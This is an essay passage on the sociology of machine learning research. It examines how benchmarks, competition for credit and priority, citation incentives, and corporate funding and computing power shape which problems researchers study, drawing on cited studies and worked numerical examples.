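Progress is also harder to see than frequent leaderboard updates make it seem. Hendrycks and Woodside estimated that a paper that really advances a given problem appears only once every six months to three years. In between, researchers publish many papers that turn out not to matter, including some that improve one measure but worsen another. A student may therefore improve her score every week without contributing anything lasting.

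### Does a better score solve a real problem?

In a well-known 2012 critique of benchmark research, Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher then at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, complained that researchers would download a dataset about flowers or mushrooms, report that their method was slightly more accurate than the last one, and never ask a biologist whether the difference mattered. She pointed out that 80 percent accuracy might be fine for sorting irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. She wanted researchers to aim for practical results, such as saving lives or money.

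Twelve years later, Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024), in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*, made a similar case with newer examples. Image recognition is a single task on a benchmark, but its users have different needs. People who map land from satellite pictures cover huge areas with limited equipment, so they need a method that uses little computing power. People who count animals from photographs need to know how uncertain each identification is, because ecologists feed the counts into statistical models. The most accurate method could fail to meet either need. On many problems with satellite data, a random forest (an older method that combines the votes of many simple decision rules) beats the more celebrated neural networks.

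Standard tests can also hide a failure. Researchers usually divide their data at random into a training set and a test set. If the data are satellite pictures of farms, neighbouring fields will end up in both sets, and the program will score higher than it would in a country missing from the data. Rolnick and colleagues recommend holding back whole regions for the test set instead.

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that ImageNet was only a test bed for methods that researchers could use elsewhere. For example, residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a signal past some of a network's layers, helped with ImageNet and later with speech and text. Hardt's evidence on rankings supports this defence.

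Donoho's essay suggests a second reply, to build challenges around problems that people actually have. Entrants in the CASP contest, held roughly every two years since 1994, predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Biologists want to know these shapes, so improving the score is nearly the same as answering their question better.

Researchers can use stable rankings to judge which method is likely to be more accurate, but a mapping agency can't use them to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the cost of running that method. CASP works because scientists agreed on what counts as a good answer, and in many applications reaching that agreement is the main difficulty. Rolnick and colleagues accept that benchmarks for particular applications are extremely useful, but doubt that any fixed set could cover the uses people have for machine learning.

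Useful work can lead to general methods, so a researcher doesn't have to choose between the two. Researchers developed Fourier neural operators to solve the equations of fluid flow, and now also use them to work with climate data and predict the properties of materials. The iNaturalist dataset came out of work on identifying wild species and has become a popular test of how well programs learn categories with few examples.

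Application research is less attractive to someone who enjoys quick feedback, though. Before running an experiment, the researcher may have to spend months with doctors, officials or farmers to learn what they need and win their trust. Reviewers may then object that the datasets are unfamiliar or the method too simple. A researcher who cares about the problem and finds it interesting could still prefer a benchmark that gives her a result the same day.

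### When companies hold the top scores

Benchmarks stop being useful for comparison once the best methods all get nearly everything right. The best programs reach about 99.87 percent accuracy on MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits, and researchers consider it solved. ImageNet took most of a decade to reach that point. Tests for language models have tended to reach it faster, and by 2026 some that experts had designed to be extremely hard had stayed useful for little more than a year. Hardt calls this an existential problem for benchmarking. As models surpass the people who evaluate them, researchers run out of ways to test new ones.

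Companies train the highest-scoring language models, and much of the improvement has come from more data and more processors. Hendrycks and Woodside thought in 2022 that this made language research less interesting for many academics. Image recognition had been popular partly because one person with a good idea could improve on the best result, which is harder when improvement depends on having more processors than a student can get.

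One response has been to study the tests themselves. This can satisfy curiosity without a giant model, and Hardt's essay describes several such puzzles. For example, language models are trained on huge collections of web pages, and nobody outside the company that built a model can be sure what its training data included. A weaker model may beat a stronger one because it happened to be trained on similar questions. Hardt proposes training every model on the same data for the task before comparing them.

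Combining many tests into one ranking creates another puzzle. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests out of three, and a leaderboard ranks models by their average position. A's positions are 1, 1 and 2, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so A leads. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tests but finish between B and A on the third. A's positions become 1, 1 and 4, while B's stay the same, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models can also reorder the top contenders on popular benchmarks. The more varied the tests are, the more sensitive the ranking becomes to such irrelevant changes.

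Researchers have also tried using one language model to mark the answers of another, which is much cheaper than paying people, but these judges favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for the bias with a small number of human marks. When the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, though, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human marks would.

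## The view that researchers compete for credit

On another view, researchers mostly compete for credit from other researchers. They hurry to publish because of science's priority rule, the custom that the first person to publish a result gets nearly all the credit for it. Not everyone who holds this view thinks it reflects badly on science. Some philosophers have argued that ambitious researchers divide themselves among problems better than high-minded ones would.

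### Why being first matters

In 1957 the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why scientists had so often quarrelled over who made a discovery first, as Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz did for years over calculus. He thought they were defending a rule about credit rather than just acting out of vanity, because friends and bystanders with nothing to gain often joined these fights and were just as indignant. A scientist who publishes a discovery gives it away, because anyone can then use it. She keeps only the recognition for having made it, so a rival who falsely claims it seems to be stealing.

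It isn't always clear who discovered something first. Gross, in *Do disputes over priority tell us anything about science?*, argues that there is no objective moment of discovery, and that scientists decide afterwards what counts as one by how they read each other's articles. His example is the conflict between Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally over a brain hormone called TRF. Machine learning has similar disputes. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has complained for years that well-known accounts of deep learning leave out people who published the main ideas earlier. The two sides usually agree on when the papers were published but disagree about whether an older paper really contained the newer idea, which the date on a preprint can't settle.

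### The Matthew effect

Researchers who do similar work don't always get similar credit. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (Merton, 1968) draws on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. The laureates repeatedly told her that famous scientists got too much credit, both for joint papers and for discoveries that an unknown person had also made independently. One chemist said that people who saw his name on a paper tended to forget the other names. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have plenty receive more. He found the laureates believable because they benefited from the pattern they described.

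Merton thought the effect was unfair to individuals but might help science as a whole. Nobody can read everything, so scientists use authors' names to decide what to read. In one study, psychologists based 15 to 23 percent of their choices of articles on who wrote them. A good idea may therefore spread faster when a famous scientist publishes it, while an equally good one from an unknown scientist may go unread. Merton retells a story in which a committee of the British Association turned down a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from it, then found merits in the paper after learning he had written it.

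Prestige also brings money, equipment and good students, which bring more prestige. Six American universities awarded 22 percent of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 percent of the PhDs who later became Nobel laureates had trained there. Part of the gap presumably arose because these universities attracted the strongest students.

Machine learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, which should weaken the Matthew effect in peer review. But many people first see a paper as a preprint, which shows the names. A student who publishes with a famous supervisor gains readers, though an employer may later wonder how much of the work was hers. The custom of listing the main contributor first partly solves this problem.

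### Kitcher's chemists

Merton left open how many people should work independently on the same problem before extra effort becomes wasteful. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) asked the related question of how a community should divide itself between rival methods. He imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule and can either study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method is more likely to work, so if each chemist chooses the best method, they all choose that one. They then never find the structure if only model-building could have revealed it.

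Kitcher imagined chemists competing for a prize that goes to whoever finds a molecule's structure. He assumed that if a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win. A chemist's chance of winning is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. As more chemists take up the X-ray method, each one's chance falls, and eventually some have a better chance of winning by building models instead.

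In one version of Kitcher's mathematical model, n people using a method succeed with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly adding people raises the chance of success toward p. When N people seeking a prize choose between two methods and k is large, about p₁N/(p₁ + p₂) of them end up using the better one, where p₁ is its value of p and p₂ is the other method's.

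For example, suppose there are 100 chemists, p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.4 and k is 0.1. If they all seek the prize, 56 will use the X-ray method and 44 will build models, and the chance that someone finds the structure will be 89 percent. The best possible split, 51 and 49, would raise that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If everyone used X-rays, the chance would be only 50 percent. These figures assume, as Kitcher does for simplicity, that the two methods can't both succeed.

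Prize-seekers do worse when a method needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher also considered the case where the first few people on a method achieve little, later ones add much more, and the gains then level off. In an example with the same 100 chemists, a method reaches its full potential with 30 people. If everyone starts on X-rays, each has a 0.5 percent chance of the prize. Someone who leaves alone to build models cuts her chance to about 0.13 percent, so nobody leaves. But if five people leave together, each has a chance of about 0.59 percent. Kitcher therefore saw some value in laboratory directors who can take their students with them when they change direction.

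Something similar may happen in machine learning. A new kind of neural network usually needs software, training tricks and many experiments before it can compete with an established one. A student working alone may give up before reaching that point, while a group of ten could make enough progress to attract other researchers.

People also can't switch methods as easily as Kitcher's chemists do. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) points out that moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice, and argues that institutions, especially those that train and recruit scientists, also affect how a community divides its work. Machine learning researchers share much of their basic training, which makes switching easier, but someone who has spent five years on robots still has a lot to learn before she can compete with specialists in language.

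### What the priority rule adds

In Kitcher's story, only one chemist can win the prize. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, asks why science should reward only the first group to make a discovery, even if another was just about to make it. He treats this priority rule as a way to distribute effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. He argues that it works especially well when a second success adds little to the first.

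Suppose two groups try different methods on the same question, and one has a 60 percent chance of success and the other 30 percent, independently. If every success earned the same reward, the stronger group could expect twice as much as the weaker. Now suppose only the first success earns a reward, and that when both groups succeed, either is equally likely to have been first. The stronger group's chance of a reward becomes 51 percent and the weaker group's 21 percent, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. The priority rule therefore makes the stronger method relatively more attractive. This makes sense because society gains nothing from a second group finding the same answer, so the weaker group's contribution is to raise the chance that anyone answers the question from 60 to 72 percent, or only 12 points.

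In machine learning, a second group's work on the same problem is often useful, even though a second proof of a theorem may add little. If the group reaches the same benchmark score by a different method, engineers may find the new method cheaper to run. If it repeats the original experiment and gets a different result, it shows that the original claim was less secure than it looked. A strict priority rule gives researchers too little reason to do either. Conferences soften the rule by letting groups publish similar work that appeared at about the same time.

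### A worked example

This illustration uses invented numbers. A hundred researchers each choose between problem A and problem B. If n people work on a problem, someone solves it with probability n/(n + 20). Twenty people have an even chance, and each additional person raises the chance by less than the one before. Solving A earns 3 units of credit and solving B earns 1, and everyone working on a problem has an equal chance of getting the credit for it.

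If n people work on A, each can expect 3/(n + 20) units. The other 100 − n people work on B, and each can expect 1/(120 − n). Researchers who want credit will keep switching until these amounts are equal, which happens when 85 people work on A and 15 on B.

The value of this split to society depends on how much the solutions are worth. The table shows the expected total value when A is worth three times as much as B, in line with the credit, and when both are worth the same.

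| People on A and B | A worth 3, B worth 1 | Both worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 2.50 | 0.83 |
| 85 and 15 | 2.86 | 1.24 |
| 69 and 31 | 2.93 | 1.38 |
| 50 and 50 | 2.86 | 1.43 |

If credit matches worth, the credit-seekers do much better than people who all choose A, and come close to the best split of about 69 and 31. But a funder who sent half the researchers to each problem, without knowing which was more valuable, would have done exactly as well. Credit-seeking looks good here mainly because it is being compared with everyone choosing the same problem.

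The credit-seekers still crowd A somewhat. The 85th person to join expects about 0.029 units of credit but raises the expected value of the work on A by only about 0.0055. Most of her expected credit would otherwise have gone to the 84 people already there. She would add almost three times as much value on B, but she stays on A because she would expect slightly less credit on B.

Credit can also be out of proportion to a problem's value. If the problems are equally worthwhile, an even split is best, and the credit-seekers lose about 13 percent of the possible value. If B is worth three times as much as A, they produce a value of 2.10, while the best split would again produce 2.93. Researchers may know that B matters more and still work on A because they need the credit. Safety research could be in B's position if reviewers and employers undervalue it.

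*Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people who want the truth wouldn't all choose the leading theory, because a neglected one offers more undiscovered knowledge. The example supports this, since if all 100 researchers asked where they would add the most value, they would split 69 to 31 and do better than the credit-seekers. Kitcher called such scientists altruistically rational, and thought real people only imperfectly altruistic. So he gave a reason to prefer ambition over truth-seeking only when the truth-seekers ignore what everyone else is doing.

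Unequal credit can reduce crowding in this example. Suppose 20 of the researchers are famous, they all work on A, and each is twice as likely to get the credit as an unknown colleague there. A becomes less attractive to everyone else, and the split settles at about 79 and 21. The total value rises from 2.86 to 2.91, although unknown researchers can expect less credit than before. But the Matthew effect could just as easily make crowding worse if students follow famous researchers to their topics, hoping to work with them or be noticed by them.

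### Novelty and early preprints

The priority rule helps explain why reviewers ask for novelty. If a result earns credit only once, a paper has to show that it contains something new.

Successful authors also stress how much they owe to earlier work. In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) analysed the values expressed in highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Of the 67 values she identified, performance was the most common, building on past work was second, and novelty was only sixth. Her sample contained only successful papers, so it couldn't show what reviewers had rejected.

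A researcher who wants credit has reason to develop methods that are new but still familiar. Reviewers may reject a method that is too close to an existing one, and few people will know how to use one that is too strange. Adding a component to a popular method avoids both problems. A student who finds that a carefully tuned old method works better than the new ones may have a more useful result, but she has to work harder to explain what is new about it.

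Researchers post preprints early partly to claim priority, since a rival might post the same idea while a conference is still reviewing their paper. But a group may post before it has finished checking its results, and other people may then build on a mistake.

### Citation counts and fashionable topics

Employers use citation counts partly because they are easy to compare. A hiring committee may not have an expert on every candidate's subject, but anyone can look up how often a candidate has been cited. The use of citation counts in hiring gives researchers a reason to prefer topics whose papers get many citations.

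Researchers who want citations have more to gain from a growing topic than from a big one. If a topic has 1,000 papers a year, and each cites 30 papers on the topic from the year before, then each paper receives 30 citations on average as long as the topic stays the same size. The average is the same for a topic with 50 papers a year. But if the number of papers on the first topic doubles, next year's 2,000 papers will contain 60,000 citations, or 60 for each of this year's papers. Researchers who expect a topic to grow therefore have a reason to join it early, and by joining they make it grow.

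Researchers distribute citations unequally, which the average doesn't show. Among papers published at 12 conferences in 2016, the top 1 percent received 52.7 percent of all citations. If 1,000 papers shared 100,000 citations in that way, the top ten would average 5,270 each and the other 990 about 48. The paper that introduced residual networks, presented at CVPR that year, is one of the most cited in any science.

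Very productive scientists also account for many of the most cited papers across science. *Newton hypothesis*, an essay on the website Nintil, cites a 2014 study in which Ioannidis and colleagues examined some 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. Only about 1 percent published every year, but they accounted for 40 percent of all papers and 87 percent of those with more than 1,000 citations. The Matthew effect could have contributed, as could ability or the habit of listing the head of a large laboratory on everything its members write.

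### Safe and risky topics

A few papers collect so much of the credit that ambitious researchers could have reason to take risks. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans studied risk-taking in biomedical chemistry and found that most researchers chose safer strategies. They built a network of chemicals that researchers had linked in published papers, then counted work on an existing link as conservative and work that introduced a new chemical or link as riskier. Risky papers earned more recognition on average, but they estimated that the extra reward was too small to make up for the extra risk, which fits that finding. Winners of major prizes took risks more often. Foster and colleagues thought the best explanation for why anyone took such risks was that researchers occasionally try for extraordinary success.

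Suppose a machine learning student can choose between a safe project that will bring 30 citations and a risky one with a 1 percent chance of 5,000 citations and a 99 percent chance of 5. The risky project averages about 55 citations, but it will almost certainly bring her fewer than the safe one. If she needs a job in two years, she has good reason to choose the safe project. Her supervisor may prefer the risky one, because a group with 20 such projects has an 18 percent chance of at least one great success. As last author, the supervisor would share the credit for that success, but the students whose projects failed would have little to show employers.

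Research funders have reason to want more novelty than students do. Zhuang and Acuna (2019), in *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants*, studied about 920,000 publications from 170,000 grants awarded by two US government funders, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a program on summaries of grants from the previous two years, then measured how unusual each new grant's combination of topics was.

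Papers from novel grants received more citations even after Zhuang and Acuna controlled for journal prestige, team size, grant size and the lead researcher's experience. Their model predicted about 29 citations per paper for the least novel NSF grant and 76 for the most novel, compared with 40 and 56 at the NIH. Novel grants produced about as many papers as others. These results make novelty look much less risky than Foster and colleagues found.

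The difference may arise because Zhuang and Acuna studied only funded projects. Reviewers may have turned down the weaker novel proposals, so the ones that remained could have been unusually good. The measure of novelty also differs, since a summary can combine topics in an unusual way even when the experiments are fairly safe. Their model explained only about 10 to 13 percent of the variation in citations, so a researcher couldn't rely on novelty to make a particular paper succeed.

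Novel work can also take longer to earn credit. Zhuang and Acuna cite a 2017 study by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, which found that novel papers were cited less at first but more in the long run, and tended to appear in less prestigious journals. If the same is true in machine learning, a tenured professor can wait for people to appreciate a novel paper, but one written in the third year of a doctorate may still look unsuccessful when its author applies for jobs.

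### Credit as a means to do research

Those who think curiosity motivates researchers can object that researchers want credit, such as citations, mainly so that they can keep doing research. Merton himself noted that recognition brings a scientist better facilities for further work.

People who explain research by competition can reply that the models don't depend on why researchers want credit. A researcher who needs credit to keep her job will choose between problems A and B much as one who wants it out of vanity would. Selection could produce a similar pattern even if nobody thought about credit.

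Once their jobs are safe, researchers who wanted credit only for the sake of research could move to a less fashionable problem, while those who enjoyed recognition for itself would go on seeking it. Zuckerman found that Nobel laureates put a colleague's name first on joint papers much more often after winning the prize. This suggests that they cared less about credit once they had plenty, but they may also have given up very little. One laureate told her that people would credit him with the whole paper even if his name came last.

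What researchers say about themselves doesn't settle whether they want credit for its own sake or as a means to something else. Merton cites the sociologist Norman Storer's argument that scientists deny valuing influence and authority because they are expected to be disinterested. Researchers may therefore describe credit as a means even when they enjoy it.

Cook's experience suggests that a machine learning professor who no longer cares about credit may still have to seek it for her students' sake. If she moves her group to an obscure problem, she may be happy to wait ten years for recognition, but her students will be looking for work long before then.

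## The view that money and computing power set the agenda

Some people think access to money and computing power explains what machine learning researchers study better than curiosity or ambition does. A professor who wants to move her group to an obscure problem needs stipends for her students and processors for their experiments, and whoever supplies these may prefer a different problem. If this view is right, researchers choose only among the projects they can get resources for, and a change in funding will shift the field's topics even if researchers' interests stay the same.

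Resources can influence what a researcher studies in four main ways. Companies fund university research, and they own much of the computing power and most of the largest models. Governments and foundations award grants for subjects they consider important. Supervisors have usually obtained the money already, and they assign students to the projects it pays for.

### Company funding of university research

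Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, measured company funding in four leading computer science departments, at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 professors for grants or awards from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 percent) had received money directly from at least one of the companies. When they also counted doctoral fellowships, internships, consultancies and earlier jobs, the share with a financial tie rose to 84 percent.

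The share of professors with direct company funding would be 29 percent if none of the 118 whose funding is unknown had received any, and 73 percent if all of them had. The four departments are among the richest and best connected in the world, so the figures probably overstate how common such funding was elsewhere around 2020. A single award early in a career may have had no effect on what a professor studied later.

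Abdalla and Abdalla were especially concerned about professors who had published on the ethics of AI, since such work can embarrass a company. Among those with known funding, 58 percent had received company money directly, the same share as among AI professors in general, so companies don't seem to have favoured ethics researchers over their colleagues.

Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies with the tobacco industry to explain how funding could steer research without researchers being dishonest. In the 1950s cigarette makers set up a research council, which by 1986 claimed to have spent more than $130 million on independent work and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the science was good, but the people who chose the projects, often lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and steered money towards subjects such as the basic biology of cancer.

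Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding can distort research whatever a company intends. They say they can't prove that technology companies have intentions like those of the tobacco companies, which lawsuits later exposed. Professors who need money have an incentive to adjust their proposals to what they think a company wants. There may also be a selection effect, because if a company prefers to fund professors who already see a problem as it does, their research groups will grow faster than others.

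Companies can also influence academics who take none of their money. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that AI papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as other AI papers. A student who wants people to read her work therefore has reason to build on a method that a company has made popular.

### Who builds the largest models

In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published an article in *Science* on the growing role of companies in AI research. They tracked where people with new doctorates went, who wrote conference papers, who built the largest models and who had the best scores on 20 benchmarks. Thompson told MIT Sloan that they had found academics were getting priced out.

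| Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who joined companies | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with a company coauthor | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks led by companies, alone or with universities | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

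The gap between companies and universities was especially wide in computing power. In 2021, companies' image-classification models had on average 29 times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) as universities' models. Academics in Canada can apply for time on a national computing platform. Their demand for graphics processors, the chips most often used in AI, grew 25-fold from 2013, and the platform could meet only about a fifth of it.

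Companies also dominated later counts of models. According to *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), they built all ten of the largest models in 2023. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an estimate that they produced 90 percent of notable models in 2024. "Notable" is a broader category than "largest", so the drop from the earlier 96 percent doesn't mean that universities were catching up.

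Companies build nearly all the leading language models, but academics probably still write most of the papers about them. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranked institutions by how many papers they had published on large language models. Companies led at first, but by 2024 universities such as Tsinghua in Beijing had overtaken them. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (Williams, 2026) examined 1,918 papers from the main software engineering conference. In the conference's research track from 2023 to 2026, companies took part in 23.4 percent of the papers based on language models and 16.9 percent of the others. Academics wrote 63.4 percent of the language model papers without any outside coauthors.

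A shortage of processors can nonetheless keep academics away from some topics. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024), which calls for machine learning researchers to publish more negative results, argues that reviewers reward papers too much for beating the state of the art. In areas where that takes a lot of computing power, such as text or image generation, researchers without it struggle to publish. One researcher in academia or industry complained in a 2022 survey that reviewers often rejected papers for "limited experiments, which were in fact limited because of a lack of compute".

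*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) suggests that the gap between academia and industry may be smaller in China, where government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have given researchers a great deal of money and computing power for training large models.

### Grants and supervisors

Governments spend far less on AI than companies do. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that in 2021 US agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI and the European Commission planned to spend about $1.2 billion, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Much of the company money presumably went into products. Public grants matter more in universities than these totals suggest, because they pay many of the students and staff who do the research.

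A grant can fix a group's topics for years. Suppose a funder calls for proposals on energy-efficient training, and a professor applies in 2026. She receives the money in 2027 and in 2028 recruits two doctoral students, who publish on the subject until 2032. By then the professor, the students and the funder may all be more interested in other topics.

Companies and people connected with them can also influence grants that don't come from a company's own budget. Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF) jointly sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI. Abdalla and Abdalla also cite a report in The Intercept that former Google CEO Eric Schmidt received advice on which academic AI ethicists his private foundation should fund.

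A funder has less power over researchers who can get money elsewhere. In a 2011 study, Jacob and Lefgren found that a grant from the US National Institutes of Health only slightly increased the number of papers a researcher published. One explanation is that many rejected applicants found other funding. If so, a single agency may also be unable to change what researchers study unless other funders share its priorities.

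Students have fewer alternatives than professors. In 4gravitons' *Most Academics Don't Choose Their Specialty*, a physicist turned journalist who interviews scientists compares the search for a supervisor to dating. American doctoral students looked for a professor with time and money for them, and interest in the topic was only part of the decision. In Europe, students typically applied for specific projects that already had funding. Established scientists often gave the writer unromantic reasons for their specialties, such as who had taught the introductory course. A particle physics student replied that he had no say in the details of his search for new particles, and joked that he studied them "because my advisor says so".

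This is one person's impression of science in general. Supervisors may have less control over students' topics in machine learning, because a student who can test an idea on a single processor has more freedom than one who needs a particle collider. But machine learning students use their group's code, data and processors, so it is easiest for them to work on what the group already does. Even a student who never reads a call for proposals may therefore spend years on a topic that a funder chose.

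### Has AI research narrowed?

If resources determine what researchers study, and a few companies control most of the resources, AI research might become less varied. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested this with the 1.84 million papers on arXiv up to August 2020. They picked out the AI papers, used a program to sort the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics, and calculated how diverse the papers were each year.

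One of their measures, the Rao-Stirling index, reflects both how evenly researchers spread their work over topics and how different the topics are. For each pair of topics, it multiplies the two topics' shares of the research by the distance between them, which is larger if they seldom appear in the same paper. It then adds up the results for all pairs. If a field has two topics with equal shares and a distance of 1, the index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.25. If one topic grows to 90 percent of the research, the index falls to 0.09. If the shares stay equal but the distance is only 0.2, the index is 0.05.

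On this measure, and on a simpler one that ignores distance, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017, even though most of the AI papers on arXiv in 2020 had appeared since 2018. Some checks with other methods showed a slight decline in the last years. A third measure, based on how different the topics are but not on how many people work on them, levelled off earlier.

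Klinger and colleagues found that papers with company authors were less diverse on every measure than papers without them. Companies specialised in subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and software for graphics processors. Academics did relatively more work on medical scans, epidemics, and legal and ethical questions.

The difference was less clear when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organisations and adjusted for how much each had published. Companies' research was narrower in all 12 versions of this comparison that they ran with the first two measures, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only three.

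Some famous universities also worked on a narrow range of topics. After allowing for size and type of organisation, the group with the least diverse research included MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, as well as Google and Microsoft, though the estimates were imprecise. Abdalla and Abdalla had found that company funding was common at three of these four universities, so it may have helped narrow their research. But competition for credit could have had the same effect if researchers at famous universities crowd into the most prestigious topics.

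Klinger and colleagues also describe how a field can settle on one approach without anyone planning it. Researchers had introduced many of the main ideas of deep learning by the 1980s, but could use them on a large scale only in the 2010s, when they had enough data and suitable graphics processors, chips that engineers had developed for video games. Success attracted investment, which paid for more data and computing power and made deep learning still more attractive. Anyone with a promising alternative had to compete without these advantages.

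The arXiv data end before most of the boom in language models. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) extends some of the evidence to early 2025. It found a deepening divide between institutions and less collaboration between universities and companies than expected, but left open whether their research topics were also diverging.

### What researchers say limits them

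In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University asked AI researchers in the United States what held their work back. It drew up a list of about 31,000 people, most of whom had published in leading journals and conferences, and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked in universities. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) concluded from the answers that most researchers had bigger problems than a lack of computing power.

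| Question | People and skills | Computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| Would be their first priority if their budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |

Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or researchers than because they lacked computing power. In the previous two years, 43 percent had never rejected a project for lack of computing power. But 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project for that reason, so a shortage of computing power often affected how they did their research even when it didn't stop a project.

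Academics and company researchers reported similar hours of processor use on their most demanding projects, although academics may have had slower processors. Academics were more likely to say that their need for computing power had grown faster than their access to it. Even so, CSET reported that most academics didn't regard computing power as a major reason to leave for a company.

These answers count against the idea that computing power is the main limit on academic research, but not against the broader idea that money is, because hiring researchers and collecting data also cost money. A professor who would spend a larger budget on staff may have enough processors and still be unable to afford the project she wants.

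The survey could also have missed people who had adapted to the shortage. One respondent wanted more computing power but wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that there was enough such work for several lifetimes. This researcher might never reject a project for lack of processors, because they would not plan one that needed more than they had. But with so many good alternatives, they may not have lost much.

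The answers also date from a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The respondents who used the most computing power were the most worried about getting enough of it, and academics among them were the most worried. More academics have taken up language models since then, so the proportion who feel short of computing power has probably grown.

### Does money change topics or follow them?

Funding for a topic and research on it could grow together even if funders only backed what researchers had already made popular. Deep learning partly fits this pattern. Hinton's university group won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and much of the big companies' investment came afterwards. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, found that companies' share of deep learning papers at leading conferences had been rising for years but rose faster after 2012. The largest technology companies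 accounted for most of the increase.

A company researcher interviewed for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* in the mid-2010s thought that the new interest from companies had changed the course of very few academic projects. This testimony is useful because the researcher saw the change firsthand, but projects that were never started are harder to notice than those that changed direction.

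A better test would give similar researchers different amounts of a resource for reasons unrelated to their topics. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, found something close to this in XSEDE, a US programme that gave scientists time on supercomputers. A committee first judged how much time each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Scientists always wanted more than the machines could supply, so a formula then cut the recommended amounts. Two projects with the same needs could therefore receive different amounts of time, depending on how busy the machines were that quarter. The formula favoured projects with NSF funding, so Boudou and McKeon controlled for that.

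One study of 711 projects from 2015 to 2022 found that when a project received 10 percentage points more of the computing time it needed, it produced about 15 percent more papers. Researchers with more computing time also chose newer and less popular topics, covered a wider range of subjects, and, in their most exploratory papers, moved further from their earlier work. Their papers appeared in journals of similar quality but received fewer citations, perhaps because fewer people worked on those topics.

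This is good evidence that resources can change what scientists study. It also suggests that scarcity pushes them towards safe, popular subjects, since people with more computing time took up more unusual ones. But Boudou and McKeon couldn't rule out that the researchers already had a list of projects, did the conventional ones first and used the extra computing time to reach the others. In that case, the extra time would have changed which projects they finished, but not which ones they preferred.

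Most of the projects were also outside AI, and the most common fields were materials research and biophysics. An academic in machine learning might spend extra computing time on an unusual idea, or on training a larger language model much like those companies already have. The XSEDE results make the first use plausible, but they can't show which would be more common.

### Working without the largest models

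Universities traditionally did more of the basic research in AI and companies more of the applications. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* describes how a few companies have begun to erase this division. In 2017, for example, Google researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind most language models, which was both a basic advance and quickly useful in products. Some company researchers interviewed for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* thought academics should concentrate on "the things that business isn't interested in".

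Academics who can't train the largest models still have several kinds of work open to them:

- They can evaluate models that other people have trained, or study whether the tests themselves are reliable.
- They can work on theory.
- They can do interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.
- They can build small models or find ways to make training cheaper. Gelles and colleagues cite several cases in which researchers reproduced a company's results at lower cost or with a smaller model.
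- They can apply existing methods to subjects such as medicine, where access to patients' data and doctors' knowledge may matter more than processors.

There is little evidence on how common each choice is. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) describes universities as typically focusing on efficiency, robustness and theory, and companies as leaning towards large-scale deployment and commercial applications, but it does not give the share of academics working on each topic. Klinger and colleagues showed that academics were relatively specialised in medical applications before 2020, but not that most academics worked on them.

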